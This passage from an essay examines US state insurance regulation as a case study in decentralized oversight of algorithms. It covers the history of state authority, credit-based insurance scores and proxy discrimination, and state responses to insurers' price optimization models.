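# State Insurance Regulation as a Test of Decentralized Oversight of Algorithms

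## How insurance is regulated state by state

In the United States, the states regulate insurance, with little federal involvement. Each of the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the territories has its own insurance department, headed by an official usually called the commissioner. In most states the governor appoints the commissioner, though a handful elect theirs. The commissioners draft common rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), a private association that cannot require any state to adopt them.

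State insurance departments have about thirty years' experience with predictive models, because insurers began to use credit scores in the 1990s. Their record is therefore evidence on whether many separate regulators, each with powers over one industry, can oversee algorithms as well as a central authority could, a question that AI has made pressing. Judging that record requires knowing how insurers use models and what powers commissioners have over that use.

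### What insurers decide, and how they set a price

An insurer makes three kinds of decisions about a customer. Underwriting is the decision whether to accept an applicant, and on what terms. Rating sets the price, called the premium. Claims handling determines which claims to pay after a loss, how much to pay, and which claims to investigate for fraud. Insurers can use models for all three, but rating is the best documented because insurers generally have to justify their prices to a regulator.

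The standard tool for rating is the generalized linear model, or GLM. An actuary takes past policies and claims and fits an equation that predicts the cost of a policy from facts the insurer knows when it sells it. The usual version is linear in the logarithm of the cost, so the effects multiply:

expected cost = base cost × factor 1 × factor 2 × factor 3 …

In a hypothetical example, the base cost is $600 a year for a rural driver over 25 with an ordinary record. The model multiplies this by 1.50 for drivers under 25, by 1.20 for city drivers and by 0.80 for drivers with five years without a claim. A 23-year-old city driver with five claim-free years then has an expected cost of 600 × 1.50 × 1.20 × 0.80, or $864. If expenses and profit take 28 cents of each premium dollar, the price is 864 ÷ 0.72, or $1,200.

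Actuaries estimate all the factors together so that they don't charge drivers twice for the same risk. If young drivers live mostly in cities, a simple comparison of young and old drivers will attribute part of the cost of city traffic to age, and young city drivers will pay for it again through the city factor. A generalized linear model (GLM) instead estimates the effect of age among drivers who are alike in the other variables. The result is a table of factors that a regulator with actuarial training can check line by line, though it doesn't show why a factor predicts losses.

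### Why the states

State control of insurance began with a case the industry lost. By the 1860s several states had set up insurance departments, and companies that sold across state lines wanted a federal regulator instead, which they expected to be weaker. As Randall recounts in *Insurance Regulation in the United States* (1999), a group of New York insurers hired Samuel Paul as their agent in Virginia but refused to deposit the bond the state required. Virginia denied Paul a license, and he was convicted after selling policies anyway. The insurers used the conviction to challenge state regulation before the Supreme Court. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) the Court held that issuing an insurance policy is not commerce, which put it beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce. Two years later New York's superintendent invited the commissioners of 36 states to a meeting. Nineteen states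 were represented, and the meeting grew into the NAIC.

The arrangement lasted three-quarters of a century, until a bribery scandal in Missouri led to its end. Fire insurers there had fought the state for years over rate increases until the state's insurance superintendent settled with them in the late 1930s in exchange for payoffs from 134 companies. Missouri's attorney general took the matter to the U.S. Justice Department because the insurers had been setting prices through bureaus that spanned several states. In 1942 a grand jury indicted one such bureau, the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, and its 198 member companies under the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust statute. The Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in 1944 that insurance is interstate commerce after all. The ruling opened state insurance laws and taxes to challenge, and some insurers immediately sued over the taxes.

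The NAIC proposed a bill to restore the states' primary role in regulating insurance. Congress revised it and passed it as the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which President Roosevelt signed in March 1945. The Act declares state regulation of insurance to be "in the public interest." Ordinarily, a federal statute overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. But under section 2(b) of the Act, no federal statute may "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state law enacted to regulate insurance unless the federal statute "specifically relates" to insurance. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* calls this "reverse preemption" the statute's most distinctive feature.

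If Congress passed a general law on automated decisions that forbade something a state's insurance code permitted, the state code would normally prevail for insurers unless the federal law explicitly covered insurance. States have long faced the possibility that Congress would override their insurance rules in this way, and the federal challenges of 2025 and 2026 revive it.

Under section 2(b), general federal statutes can still apply to insurers alongside state insurance law, so long as they do not impair it. In a brief in *Humana v. Forsyth*, the Justice Department described the section as a special rule for interpreting statutes, meant to stop courts from reading a federal law as displacing state insurance regulation that Congress never had in mind. In 1999, the Supreme Court let the policyholders in that case sue a health insurer under federal racketeering law because the suit did not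 conflict with Nevada's insurance law.

Congress also left the federal antitrust laws in force wherever the states failed to regulate, which gave the states a reason to act quickly. The NAIC and a committee of industry representatives wrote model state laws, and Randall reports that most states had enacted them by the early 1950s.

### Excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory

State rating laws share the rule that rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The Colorado Revised Statutes' *Standards for rates* (2020) give a fairly full version. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce unreasonably high long-run profits, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover expected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly. Low rates are a concern because insurers collect premiums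 before they know what claims will cost, and a price war can leave them unable to pay those claims.

The third standard, that rates not be unfairly discriminatory, matters most for algorithms. Its wording misleads newcomers because insurers routinely discriminate in the sense of charging different people different prices. In Colorado, discrimination is unfair when "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses." So if the 23-year-old in the example pays $1,200 while a 45-year-old with the same expected cost and expenses pays $900, the rate is unfairly discriminatory. If the claims data support the factor of 1.50 for youth, the surcharge is fair in this sense, even though people can't choose their age, and charging everyone the same price could be unfairly discriminatory.

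An insurer may group customers by any difference that has a demonstrable "probable effect upon losses or expenses." Although "effect" suggests causation, regulators have mostly accepted statistical correlation, so "unfairly discriminatory" has mainly meant "actuarially unjustified." This reading was widely accepted for a long time because regulators could check it against claims data and because it protected solvency. An insurer that ignores real differences in cost tends to lose its low-cost customers and keep the expensive ones. Legislatures separately banned the use of traits they found objectionable on other grounds, above all race. A variable that predicts losses and is not on a list of banned traits passes both tests, even if it is also correlated with race.

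### What a commissioner can do

An insurer needs a license in every state where it sells, and the state's commissioner can suspend or revoke it. Day to day, regulators control prices mainly through rate filings, the documents an insurer submits to justify its rates. Under prior approval, the insurer must wait for the state insurance department to approve its filing, though many statutes treat a filing as approved if the department doesn't respond within a set number of days. Under file-and-use, the insurer can charge the new rates as soon as it files, and the department may object later. Many states use one system for car insurance and another for commercial lines. The department can hold back a new pricing model under prior approval until the insurer answers its questions, while under file-and-use the insurer may be using the model to price policies before anyone at the department has opened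 the filing. A model that flags suspicious claims may never appear in a rate filing under either system.

State insurance departments conduct two main kinds of examination. In a financial examination, staff review an insurer's books to see whether it can pay its claims. A market conduct examination covers how the insurer treats customers in sales, underwriting, pricing and claims, so most complaints about an algorithm would fall under it. Market conduct examinations are the weaker of the two. Investigators from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programs for Congress, visited several states in the early 2000s. In all of them except California and Ohio, the department had examined fewer than 2% of its licensed companies in 2001, according to Financial Planning's *Uniform Insurance Oversight Needed, GAO Says*. At that pace, some states would need more than a century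 to examine every company. In *Insurance Regulation* (2003), GAO urged the states to agree on common standards for market conduct examinations.

Commissioners also issue regulations and bulletins, which differ in legal force. A regulation binds insurers much as a statute does. The department issues it under powers delegated by the legislature, usually after public notice and comment. In a bulletin, the commissioner explains how the department interprets existing law. The commissioner can publish one alone, in a day. It creates no new legal duty, but an insurer that ignores it risks an examination. The NAIC writes templates for regulations and bulletins, as well as model laws. The model laws go to state legislatures, which can be slow to act. Randall reports that in the 1990s state legislators told the NAIC an average bill took three years to pass, and the Texas Legislature met only every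 other year. A model bulletin needs only a commissioner's signature, and the NAIC chose this form for AI in 2023.

An insurer that does business in forty states holds a license in each, follows each state's rating rules, and can face a market conduct examination in any of them. But the insurer's domicile, the state where it is legally based, leads the oversight of its solvency, and the other states can accept the domicile's examination report instead of sending their own examiners. Harrington (2006) defended this practice in Senate testimony, saying that it saves effort and cost.

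The practice also makes each state depend on the competence of the others. When an insurer collapses, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders' claims, up to a limit, and collect the money from the surviving insurers. GAO's *Property and Casualty Insurance* examines two large failures of the 1980s, Transit and Mission, in which claims came from more than thirty states. Through 1987, other insurers paid assessments of over $233 million for one and $221 million for the other.

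### How the NAIC got the states to agree on solvency

The NAIC has no authority over a state department and cannot fine an insurer, but it provides services that most departments would struggle to provide for themselves: a standard form for insurers' annual statements, examination handbooks, national databases, training, and an electronic system for rate filings. Insurers pay for much of this. In 1997, according to Randall, their data-filing fees provided $19.3 million of the NAIC's $43 million in revenue, and the states contributed $1.4 million.

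The accreditation program is the association's most ambitious use of this position, and it began in response to a rise in insurer failures. Failures had long averaged about four a year. Fifteen companies failed in 1983, and the yearly count then stayed in double digits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Insolvencies Soaring; Early ‘80s Price-Slashing Spree Blamed*. A House subcommittee under John Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, investigated the largest collapses and in 1990 published a report, *Failed Promises*, that blamed both managers and regulators. According to Randall, Congress's investigators found that most states did not require independent verification of the annual statements on which they relied. They also found that examiners came every three to five years, if at all, and brought no actuary in half the states. Minimum capital requirements were unrelated to the risks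 an insurer took on.

Representative John Dingell introduced bills in 1992 and 1993 to create a federal solvency commission whose standards would override state law. The states would have continued to regulate rates, policy forms and market conduct.

By then the NAIC had adopted minimum standards for state solvency regulation, in June 1989, and, a year later, a program to certify the departments that met them. A team of about five outsiders spent roughly five days at a department, checking its laws, examination practice and staffing. A committee of commissioners then voted on whether to certify it. Each department was to have a full review every five years, with a lighter check in between.

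A certificate alone would not have persuaded many legislatures to act, so the NAIC designed a penalty that other states would impose. Through a model law, states agreed to stop accepting examination reports from unaccredited departments starting in January 1994. An insurer based in an unaccredited state could face a second examination at its own expense, and the NAIC expected such insurers to lobby their home legislatures. But a report still counted if one examiner from an accredited state had taken part and vouched for the work. Large insurers usually had joint examinations anyway, so critics dismissed the sanction as cosmetic.

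The states still converged quickly. Florida and New York won accreditation in December 1990. By April 1992, nine states were accredited and 42 had passed packages of laws aimed at meeting some of the standards, as Richard Fogel of GAO told Dingell's subcommittee in *Insurance Regulation* (1992). By the end of that year, 19 states were accredited. On December 6, 1993, weeks before the penalty took effect, the association announced that the total was 32, in *NAIC Reports 32 States Now Certified Under Its Accreditation Program*. GAO counted 47 states and the District of Columbia in August 2001. As of January 2026, all fifty states, the District, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands are accredited, according to the NAIC's *Financial Regulation Standards and Accreditation Program* (2026).

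Accredited states did not always regulate strictly. Fogel told Congress in 1992 that one accredited state had not examined some of its largest insurers for eight to ten years, and that another required only $300,000 in capital and $300,000 in initial surplus from a life insurer of any size. A year later, in *Insurance Regulation* (1993), he found that examinations in seven of the ten most recently accredited states departed from the NAIC's own handbook in areas crucial to solvency. The same testimony describes how a common standard was weakened. After one holding company had drained its insurance subsidiaries to pay its own debts, the NAIC's model law required a commissioner's approval for any dividend above the lesser of two thresholds. In 1991 the NAIC told states to adopt that wording exactly, but after insurers, regulators and legislators protested, it accepted eight alternatives. Six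 states that already had the strict wording then adopted a looser one or considered it.

The program could also penalize a capable department. The NAIC suspended New York's accreditation in March 1993 because a state senator had blocked two of the required laws, yet that same year it told Congress that New York's department did "a superb job." Randall concludes that the program served mainly to keep the federal government out of insurance regulation. The timing supports this. Republicans won Congress in 1994, Dingell lost his chairmanship, and the NAIC began to extend deadlines and relax standards. In 1996 it agreed that a state could meet a standard through an established practice instead of a law. Several departments that had failed to qualify now did, so part of the later convergence came from weaker standards. New York regained accreditation only in 2009, as Insurance Journal reported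 in *New York Earns Accreditation by Insurance Commissioners' Group*.

Still, calling the accreditation program "window dressing" is too harsh. Washington State lost its accreditation in 1999 after an NAIC audit found too few staff and poor examination procedures. Its next commissioner made regaining it his top priority and succeeded in 2001 (Rambeck, *Washington Regains NAIC Solvency Accreditation*, 2001). GAO, the program's most persistent critic, credited it in 2001 with getting nearly all states to adopt a basic set of solvency requirements. But these requirements fell far short of ensuring competent supervision. The same GAO investigation, *Insurance Regulation* (2001), found that weak regulation in Tennessee, Mississippi and three other states had allowed a $200 million fraud to run for eight years and bring down seven insurers.

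The accreditation program never covered market conduct, which is how insurers treat their customers. An NAIC subcommittee voted unanimously in 1991 to publish draft market conduct standards, but a former NAIC president warned of an industry backlash, and insurers, led by State Farm, soon began withholding part of their database fees. The gap was visible in states like Indiana, which had been accredited since 1994. Its insurance department received more than 21,000 consumer complaints between 1993 and 1997 and brought one disciplinary action in response. It employed no market conduct investigators. So when algorithms became a consumer issue, the states had a common system for overseeing solvency but very little in common for overseeing the treatment of customers.

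### The case for many regulators, and against

The oldest argument for state regulation is that fifty states can experiment with different rules and copy the ones that work. This requires states to adopt rules that differ in substance, someone to measure the results, and other states to notice them. Randall objects that the NAIC, by pressing for uniform laws, removes the variety that such experiments depend on.

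Defenders also claim that state departments know their own markets and consumers better than a distant agency would. That is plausible for hurricane damage in Florida, but less obviously true for a pricing model that a national vendor has built from national data, where the scarce knowledge is statistical. Redundancy is perhaps the more promising argument for algorithms, since several departments may look at the same model and one may catch what the others missed. But departments that rely on each other's reports, as they do for solvency, can all miss the same problem.

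One drawback of state regulation is that departments are uneven in skill and money. A department without an actuary cannot review a GLM, let alone a more opaque model, and accreditation did not fix that in Indiana. Insurers also complain about duplicated work. They once preferred state regulation, but *The Future of Insurance Regulation* (Grace and Klein 2009) describes how many national companies came to see it as a drag on their efficiency and to support a federal system. If those companies are right, the record on algorithms should show many departments asking the same insurers the same questions and learning little more than one department would have.

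The last argument concerns states with weak oversight. In September 2026 Marc Rowan, the chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, criticized Delaware's regulators for missing more than $20 billion of loans that insurers had misclassified, and warned that states may loosen their rules to attract companies. *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that the NAIC, responding to Senator Elizabeth Warren's questions about gaps in its oversight, said the system was adapting as it always had. Rowan's worry applies only partly to pricing models. An insurer can choose its lead solvency regulator by choosing its domicile, but Colorado's rating law protects a driver in Denver wherever the insurer is domiciled. Lax rating rules therefore mostly expose a state's own residents. A strict state's rules may even affect the models used in other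 states, if insurers find it cheaper to run one compliant model everywhere than to maintain a different one for each state.

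## Credit scores and price optimization, 1990s to 2016

State insurance departments first faced opaque pricing models in the 1990s, when car and home insurers began using customers' credit histories to set prices. Two decades later they faced price optimization, in which an insurer sets a price partly by predicting whether the customer will leave. The record of both cases includes enough dates to show how long the states took to respond and how much they eventually agreed.

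### How credit scores spread

A credit-based insurance score is a number that summarizes a person's credit history. Typical inputs are late payments, bankruptcies, how close the person is to their credit limits, recent applications for credit, and the age and type of their accounts. Insurers use the score to predict claims, not to predict whether a customer will pay the premium.

According to the Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a developer starts with a large set of past policies and looks up each customer's credit record as it stood when the policy period began. The developer then fits a model that uses those records to predict losses during the period. Most models predict the loss ratio, which is claims paid divided by premiums collected. Premiums already reflect age, driving record and the other rating factors, so a credit variable that still predicts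 the loss ratio provides information about losses that the insurer's prices did not already reflect.

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, released the first modern insurance score in 1993, for home insurance, and followed it with one for car insurance in 1995. In the early 1990s Progressive used finer risk predictions to find drivers whom other insurers were overcharging, and won some of them as customers with lower prices. To compete, its rivals needed better predictions too, and many began using credit data. By 2007 all fifteen of the largest car insurers, which together had 72% of the market, used credit scores.

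The states took longer. In 1999, Virginia's Bureau of Insurance published a study of credit reports in underwriting. The NAIC's *Use of Credit Reports/Scoring in Underwriting* (2025), a chart of state rules, lists a Montana memorandum to insurers from September 2001 and bulletins from Maryland, New Mexico, Rhode Island, South Carolina and South Dakota in 2002. This early guidance came eight or nine years after the first score went on sale.

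In November 2002, the National Conference of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers separate from the NAIC, adopted a model act on credit information. The act was a compromise, and most states used it (NCOIL 2002). Under the act, an insurer may not refuse, cancel or decline to renew a policy, or raise its price, solely because of credit information. The insurer must tell applicants that it will use their credit, explain any adverse decision, recalculate the price if the credit report is wrong, and file its scoring model with the state.

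In the spring of 2003, North Dakota became the first state to enact a law based entirely on the model, according to Insurance Journal's *N.D. Enacts NCOIL Insurance Scoring Model; Kan. Bill Sent To Governor* (2003). Six other states passed laws that year that departed from the model, though only Alaska's and Virginia's were stricter (Insurance Journal, 2003). By June 2006, 48 states, all but Pennsylvania and Vermont, had some law or regulation on credit scoring. Twenty-seven had copied the model act or come very close to it, and the other 21 had adopted some of the same kinds of restrictions.

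Thirteen years after the first credit-based insurance score, twenty-seven states had adopted the model law, which is probably the fairest measure of how uniform the rules became. Even that number overstates what the system achieved, because the law's main prohibition, on using credit as the sole basis for a price, requires little of insurers. In a generalized linear model (GLM), credit is one factor among many and almost never the sole basis for the price.

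A few states went much further. Hawaii banned credit information in car insurance by statute, and California and Massachusetts kept it out through rate regulation. New Jersey also had an effective ban but later dropped it. Other states adopted rules stricter than the model act but short of a ban. Oregon stopped insurers from raising existing customers' rates because of their credit. In Idaho, the premium at the worst credit factor can be at most twice the premium at the best, all else equal. Maryland now forbids credit in home insurance but lets car insurers use it to price new policies.

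This variety allowed a useful comparison that would have been impossible under a uniform national rule. If bans made insurers unwilling to take on risky drivers, more drivers in the states with bans should have ended up in the state-run programs for people private insurers turn away. The Federal Trade Commission found that these programs were larger in the four states that did not allow scores, but they had already been larger before insurers began using scores. The programs' market share fell during the late 1990s in almost the same pattern in both groups of states. This evidence is weak, but it counts against the stronger claims on either side.

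Because rules differed by state, insurers could also limit the effect of the strictest disclosure rules. Some states required insurers to make their scoring models public, and most insurers responded by using different models in those states, so that competitors elsewhere learned nothing useful. The hope that one strict state will improve the models used everywhere did not come true here.

### The Federal Trade Commission's test

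Critics also charged that credit scores worked by standing in for race, a more serious complaint than secrecy. In 2003 Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, to investigate whether this was true.

The agency's economists obtained records of about 1.4 million car insurance policies from five companies that together had 27% of the market in 2000. The policies were in force at some time between July 2000 and June 2001. The economists added credit records, claims from an industry database, the median income of each customer's neighborhood, and data on race and ethnicity from the Social Security Administration.

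Scores did predict claims. When the economists controlled for age, driving history and other standard factors, they found that insurers had paid out 1.7 times as much on property damage liability for the lowest-scoring tenth of customers as for the highest-scoring tenth. This was mostly because low scorers filed more claims; their claims were not much larger. The score is still a poor guide to any one driver, because even the lowest-scoring tenth filed only 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars.

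Scores also differed greatly by race. Twenty-six percent of African Americans and 19 percent of Hispanics fell in the lowest tenth of scores. Neighborhood income, age and gender explained only a small part of the gap.

Neither finding shows whether the score is a proxy. Definitions of the term vary, but here it means that the score predicts claims by standing in for race, ethnicity or income. The economists examined this in three steps, first checking whether scores predicted claims among members of the same group. A score that only stood in for race would not help predict which Hispanic drivers would have higher claims. Lower scores went with higher claims within every group, so the score could not be only a proxy.

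The score could still be partly a proxy for race if average claims differed between groups for reasons the other rating factors missed, and they did. With those factors held constant but scores left out, insurers had paid out 48% more on bodily injury coverage for African Americans than for non-Hispanic whites, and 43% more on collision coverage. For Hispanics the figures were 25% and 33%. Because both groups also have lower scores on average, a model that omits race can wrongly attribute some of that difference to the score, an error called omitted variable bias.

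In the last step, the economists measured the bias by estimating the effect of scores twice, first without and then with race, ethnicity and neighborhood income in the model. The second model removed the part of the score's effect that came from standing in for these variables. For collision coverage, the estimated risk of the lowest-scoring tenth fell from 2.03 to 1.93 times that of the highest-scoring tenth. The economists then discarded the estimated effects of race, ethnicity and income, kept the corrected effects of the score, and calculated how using scores would change each group's predicted claims.

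| Group | Median score, as a percentile of all customers | Change in predicted claims when insurers use scores | Same change, with corrected score effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Americans | 23rd | +10% | +8.9% |
| Hispanics | 32nd | +4.2% | +3.5% |
| Non-Hispanic whites | 54th | −1.6% | −1.4% |
| Asians | 52nd | −4.9% | −4.8% |

The proxy effect, which is the difference between the last two columns, accounts for about a ninth of the increase for African Americans and a sixth for Hispanics. Other rating variables, including the number of years a customer had been with the insurer, had proportionally similar proxy effects. A rule against every variable with some proxy effect would therefore prohibit much more than credit scores.

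The economists also looked for a score that would predict as well but show smaller differences between the groups. They built a baseline from 180 credit variables, then tried adding controls for race, fitting the model to white customers only, and discounting the variables with the largest racial differences. None of these models met both aims, though the agency added that someone else might still build one that did.

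Consumer and civil rights groups rejected the study, mainly because of where the data came from. The five insurers had first supplied it for research that their trade associations paid for. In a joint statement quoted in the Honolulu Advertiser, four groups compared this to a government study of smoking that used data picked by tobacco companies. In Consumer Federation of America (2007), Birny Birnbaum, a former insurance regulator, objected that the agency had endorsed credit scoring without finding an explanation for why it works. Pamela Jones Harbour, one of the agency's commissioners, dissented, according to beSpacific's *FTC Releases Report on Effects of Credit-Based Insurance Scores*.

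The complaint about the data is partly justified. The agency checked the insurers' claims against a separate database and found a similar pattern for the same year, but for the following six months the link between scores and collision claims was much flatter. The company that ran the database, ChoicePoint, also sold the score being tested. Texas provides better evidence. Its insurance department, on the legislature's orders, studied data from six large insurers and found in 2004 and 2005 that customers with lower scores filed more claims. It also matched customers to state records of race and found lower average scores among Black and Hispanic customers. The finding that scores predict claims therefore looks solid, but there is much less evidence that the proxy effect is small.

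Birnbaum's objection is different because regulators did not generally require an explanation for a correlation. State rating laws also did not generally forbid disparate impact, meaning a worse average outcome for a group that the pricing rule does not mention. The 8.9% that remained after the correction was therefore lawful in most states, and a commissioner who wanted to stop it needed another source of authority.

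### Washington's failed ban

In 2021 Mike Kreidler, Washington State's insurance commissioner, issued an emergency rule that temporarily banned credit scoring in insurance pricing, arguing that it would protect people whose finances had suffered in the pandemic. Judge Mary Sue Wilson overturned it in what Kreidler called a "narrow ruling," according to The Chronicle's *Washington Judge Throws Out Rule Against Credit Rating in Insurance Pricing*. In February 2022 Kreidler adopted a second rule through the ordinary process. It covered car, home and renters' insurance and, according to Bissett's *Washington State Judge Overturns Credit Scoring Ban*, would have lasted at least three years. Insurers sued at once, and the rule never took effect. Another judge, Indu Thomas, struck it down on July 29, as La Corte (2022) reported in *Washington judge overturns insurance rate credit scoring ban*.

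According to the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner (2022), Thomas accepted that credit scoring has a disparate impact on communities of color and that the rule protected residents from it. She also rejected the insurers' claim that Kreidler had acted arbitrarily. He still lost, because he had relied on the general rate standard when a specific state statute allowed insurers to use credit scores. Kreidler did not appeal.

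Michigan's regulator had lost a case on the same issue in 2010, when the state's Supreme Court held that the agency had no authority to ban credit scores. The legislature later passed a law that forbids insurers to base car insurance rates on them.

A commissioner, then, can use the general rate standard against a model only where the legislature hasn't already dealt with the practice. The laws of the 2000s that set conditions on credit scoring also permit it, at least by implication, and most states have such a law. California and Massachusetts had kept scores out through rate regulation. By 2022 regulators in Washington could no longer do so, and regulators in many other states would probably have found it hard.

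### Charging loyal customers more

Credit scores help an insurer estimate what a customer will cost, while price optimization models help it decide how far above or below that estimate to set the price.

The insurer first fits a demand model to records of past customers who renewed or left after a price change. The model estimates the chance that a given customer will stay at a given price. The insurer can then calculate, for each possible price:

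expected profit = chance of renewal × (price − expected cost)

Suppose two drivers each pay $1,000 a year and will each cost the insurer $900 in claims and expenses. The insurer is choosing between renewal prices of $1,020 and $1,120.

| | Chance of renewal at $1,020 | Expected profit | Chance of renewal at $1,120 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who compares prices | 90% | $108 | 45% | $99 |
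| Driver who rarely compares prices | 95% | $114 | 90% | $198 |

The insurer does best by charging the first driver $1,020 and the second $1,120. The drivers are equal risks, but the second pays $100 more because of loyalty to the insurer. In practice, insurers usually limit the calculation, for instance by keeping each new price between the current price and the actuaries' estimate of cost.

Defenders of price optimization replied that insurers had always adjusted actuaries' estimates by judgment, and that software only made the adjustments more consistent. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body, argued that in the form most relevant to filed rates, the insurer adjusts the factors in its existing rating table, so two customers with the same characteristics still pay the same price. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an insurer can still charge a whole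 group more than its claims justify. If drivers over 60 seldom shop around, for example, the insurer can raise the factor for all of them.

Consumer advocates expected the poor to lose most because they thought poor people shopped around less. The evidence for this was mixed. In an Insurance Information Institute poll, 68% of people earning under $35,000 said they had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, more than in any other income group. A 2015 survey by the Insurance Research Council asked instead who had shopped in the past year, and found the lowest rate, 21%, among households earning under $20,000. Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped and Hispanic respondents the least.

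### A year of bulletins

The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology, found that Allstate was telling investors about its price optimization as early as 2011. In 2013 Earnix, a company that sells price optimization software, surveyed 73 large insurers. Among those with more than $1 billion in premiums, 45% said they used some form of price optimization. Earnix had reason to make its product look popular, but regulators had little evidence to check the figure against, because few of the filings they received mentioned the practice.

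The Consumer Federation of America brought price optimization to regulators' attention. Its main evidence was an October 2013 Allstate filing in Wisconsin that divided customers into nearly 100,000 small segments. An industry spokesman was unworried, saying in United Policyholders' *Price optimization allegations challenged, NAIC investigating practice* that regulators would tell any insurer that tried to use an unapproved factor to remove it.

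Maryland was the first state to act against price optimization. Its regulators disapproved an Allstate filing in May 2014, and on October 31 they issued a bulletin that declared the practice unfairly discriminatory and gave insurers until January 1 to stop. Ohio and California followed in February 2015. By mid-November, Maryland, thirteen other states and the District of Columbia had issued bulletins or policies, and New York had sent insurers a letter demanding answers, according to an appendix to the NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015). In early 2020, The Markup counted at least 18 states and the District, the widest agreement the states are known to have reached on the subject.

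States first acted on price optimization about three years after its first known use, compared with six or more years for credit scores. Action also spread faster. Fourteen states had taken a position a little over a year after Maryland's bulletin, whereas it took more than three years for 27 to pass something like the NCOIL act. Commissioners could act alone because they were only interpreting the rate standard, and no statute blocked them, as one later did in Washington. Acting alone was faster, but it produced rules that differed between states, and most states issued nothing. Florida told insurers not to use price optimization in any manner, while Vermont's bulletin required them to disclose whether factors unrelated to risk affected a customer's premium.

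An NAIC task force adopted the white paper on November 19, 2015, and the full membership approved it in April 2016. It comes with a model bulletin that lists four practices as unfairly discriminatory: pricing based on a customer's price sensitivity, tendency to shop around, tendency to ask questions or complain, and adjustments for retention "at an individual level." But the NAIC declined to recommend a definition of price optimization, and it left insurers two openings.

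One opening was transitional pricing. When a new risk model would change premiums sharply, insurers often phase the change in, and the white paper allows prices between the current rate and the actuaries' estimate if the insurer can justify them by cost. The other opening was in the recommendation that two customers with the same "risk profile" should pay the same premium. The white paper defines a risk profile by the characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan, so an insurer that includes enough characteristics can give almost every customer a different profile, and hardly any two customers would have to be charged the same. The task force warned against classes too small to be statistically reliable and said that all rates must be based on cost. But it acknowledged that regulators lacked the data to check most insurers' models independently, which made the cost requirement hard to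 enforce.

### What Allstate did next

In Maryland, Allstate proposed a transitional plan to move customers toward the prices from its new risk model. The plan used a factor called Complementary Group Rating, which was based partly on predictions of how customers would react to rate changes. The table of factors ran to 1,101 pages. Maryland's regulators kept asking questions until Allstate supplied the plan's effect on every policy, and The Markup and Consumer Reports analyzed that data years later.

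For each of 92,722 policies, the reporters compared the price the customer was paying, the price the new risk model indicated, and the price Allstate proposed to charge. As The Markup (2020) explains in its account of the method, the plan sorted customers in a fairly simple way:

- About 52% would have received a discount or no change, with no discount larger than half a percent. The median customer in this group was overpaying by $150 and would have saved $1.92.
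- About 46% would have received an increase of up to 5%, though many were due far more.
- About 2%, or 1,831 policies, would have received increases of 9.5% to 20%. All of these customers were already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months.

Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County were due increases of about 22% each. The one paying $814 would have paid 4.8% more, and the one paying $2,617 would have paid 20% more.

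The Markup's description of this as a "suckers list" of big spenders fits only part of the evidence. These two men were not equal risks, and even after his 20% increase the second would have paid roughly $45 less than Allstate's estimate of his risk. Regulators complained more narrowly that Allstate was not limiting increases equally for customers with similar risk characteristics. The stronger case against the plan concerns customers who were owed discounts. One man was paying $6,150 for coverage that the new model priced at $1,796, and Allstate proposed to cut his premium by $5.83. Across Maryland, the withheld discounts came to more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

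The plan never took effect there, so Allstate called the reporting misleading. The analysis shows what a regulator could miss without data on individual policies, but not how Allstate's models worked in other states.

The bulletins most likely had some effect in the states that issued them and little or none elsewhere. Georgia rejected an Allstate plan in 2019, and Utah and Colorado said they had made the company remove its retention models. But eight months after the NAIC task force adopted its white paper, Allstate told Ohio's regulators that it was using such models in 23 states. In 2020 The Markup still found them in the company's current plans in at least ten states: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin, whose filing had set off the controversy. None of the ten appears in the NAIC's 2015 list of jurisdictions that had acted.

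California complicates this reading. In February 2015, its commissioner told insurers to stop using price optimization, but The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 Billion* (2022) reports claims that the company had charged loyal customers more there too. One of the documents came from an actuary working for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Allstate said it had never used price optimization in California, according to Insurance Business' *Allstate "overcharging" customers*. Farmers, another insurer, faced a class action in the state over similar allegations. It argued that customers could not sue over rates the state had approved, and settled in 2019.

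When Georgia's regulators asked Allstate whether its plan used price optimization, the company said no, partly because the term had no agreed definition. Georgia rejected the plan anyway. Arkansas officials saw nothing to prohibit because they read their law as banning only discrimination by race, color, creed or national origin.

Maryland's persistence shows how having many regulators can help, since one department asked for more than the others and uncovered how the model worked. But very little of what it learned reached the other states. The department had sent a letter disapproving the filing, but its public records listed the filing as "withdrawn" and did not include the letter. When Louisiana's regulators asked in early 2015 whether any state had disapproved the model, Allstate answered that none had. Louisiana blocked the model based on its own analysis, but its chief actuary, Rich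 Piazza, did not think regulators could count on doing so. "Heck, we don't even know half the models' names," he told The Markup. In New Mexico, where the department had approved Allstate's 2016 filing without reviewing it, officials could not say whether the company was using a retention model.

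## What proxy discrimination means and how to measure it, 2017 to 2022

In the spring of 2017, the news organization ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports published a study of car insurance prices by neighborhood. The Federal Trade Commission had tested a single rating variable ten years earlier, but the reporters examined final prices, which reflect every variable an insurer uses. They checked whether drivers in minority neighborhoods paid more than the risk there could explain.

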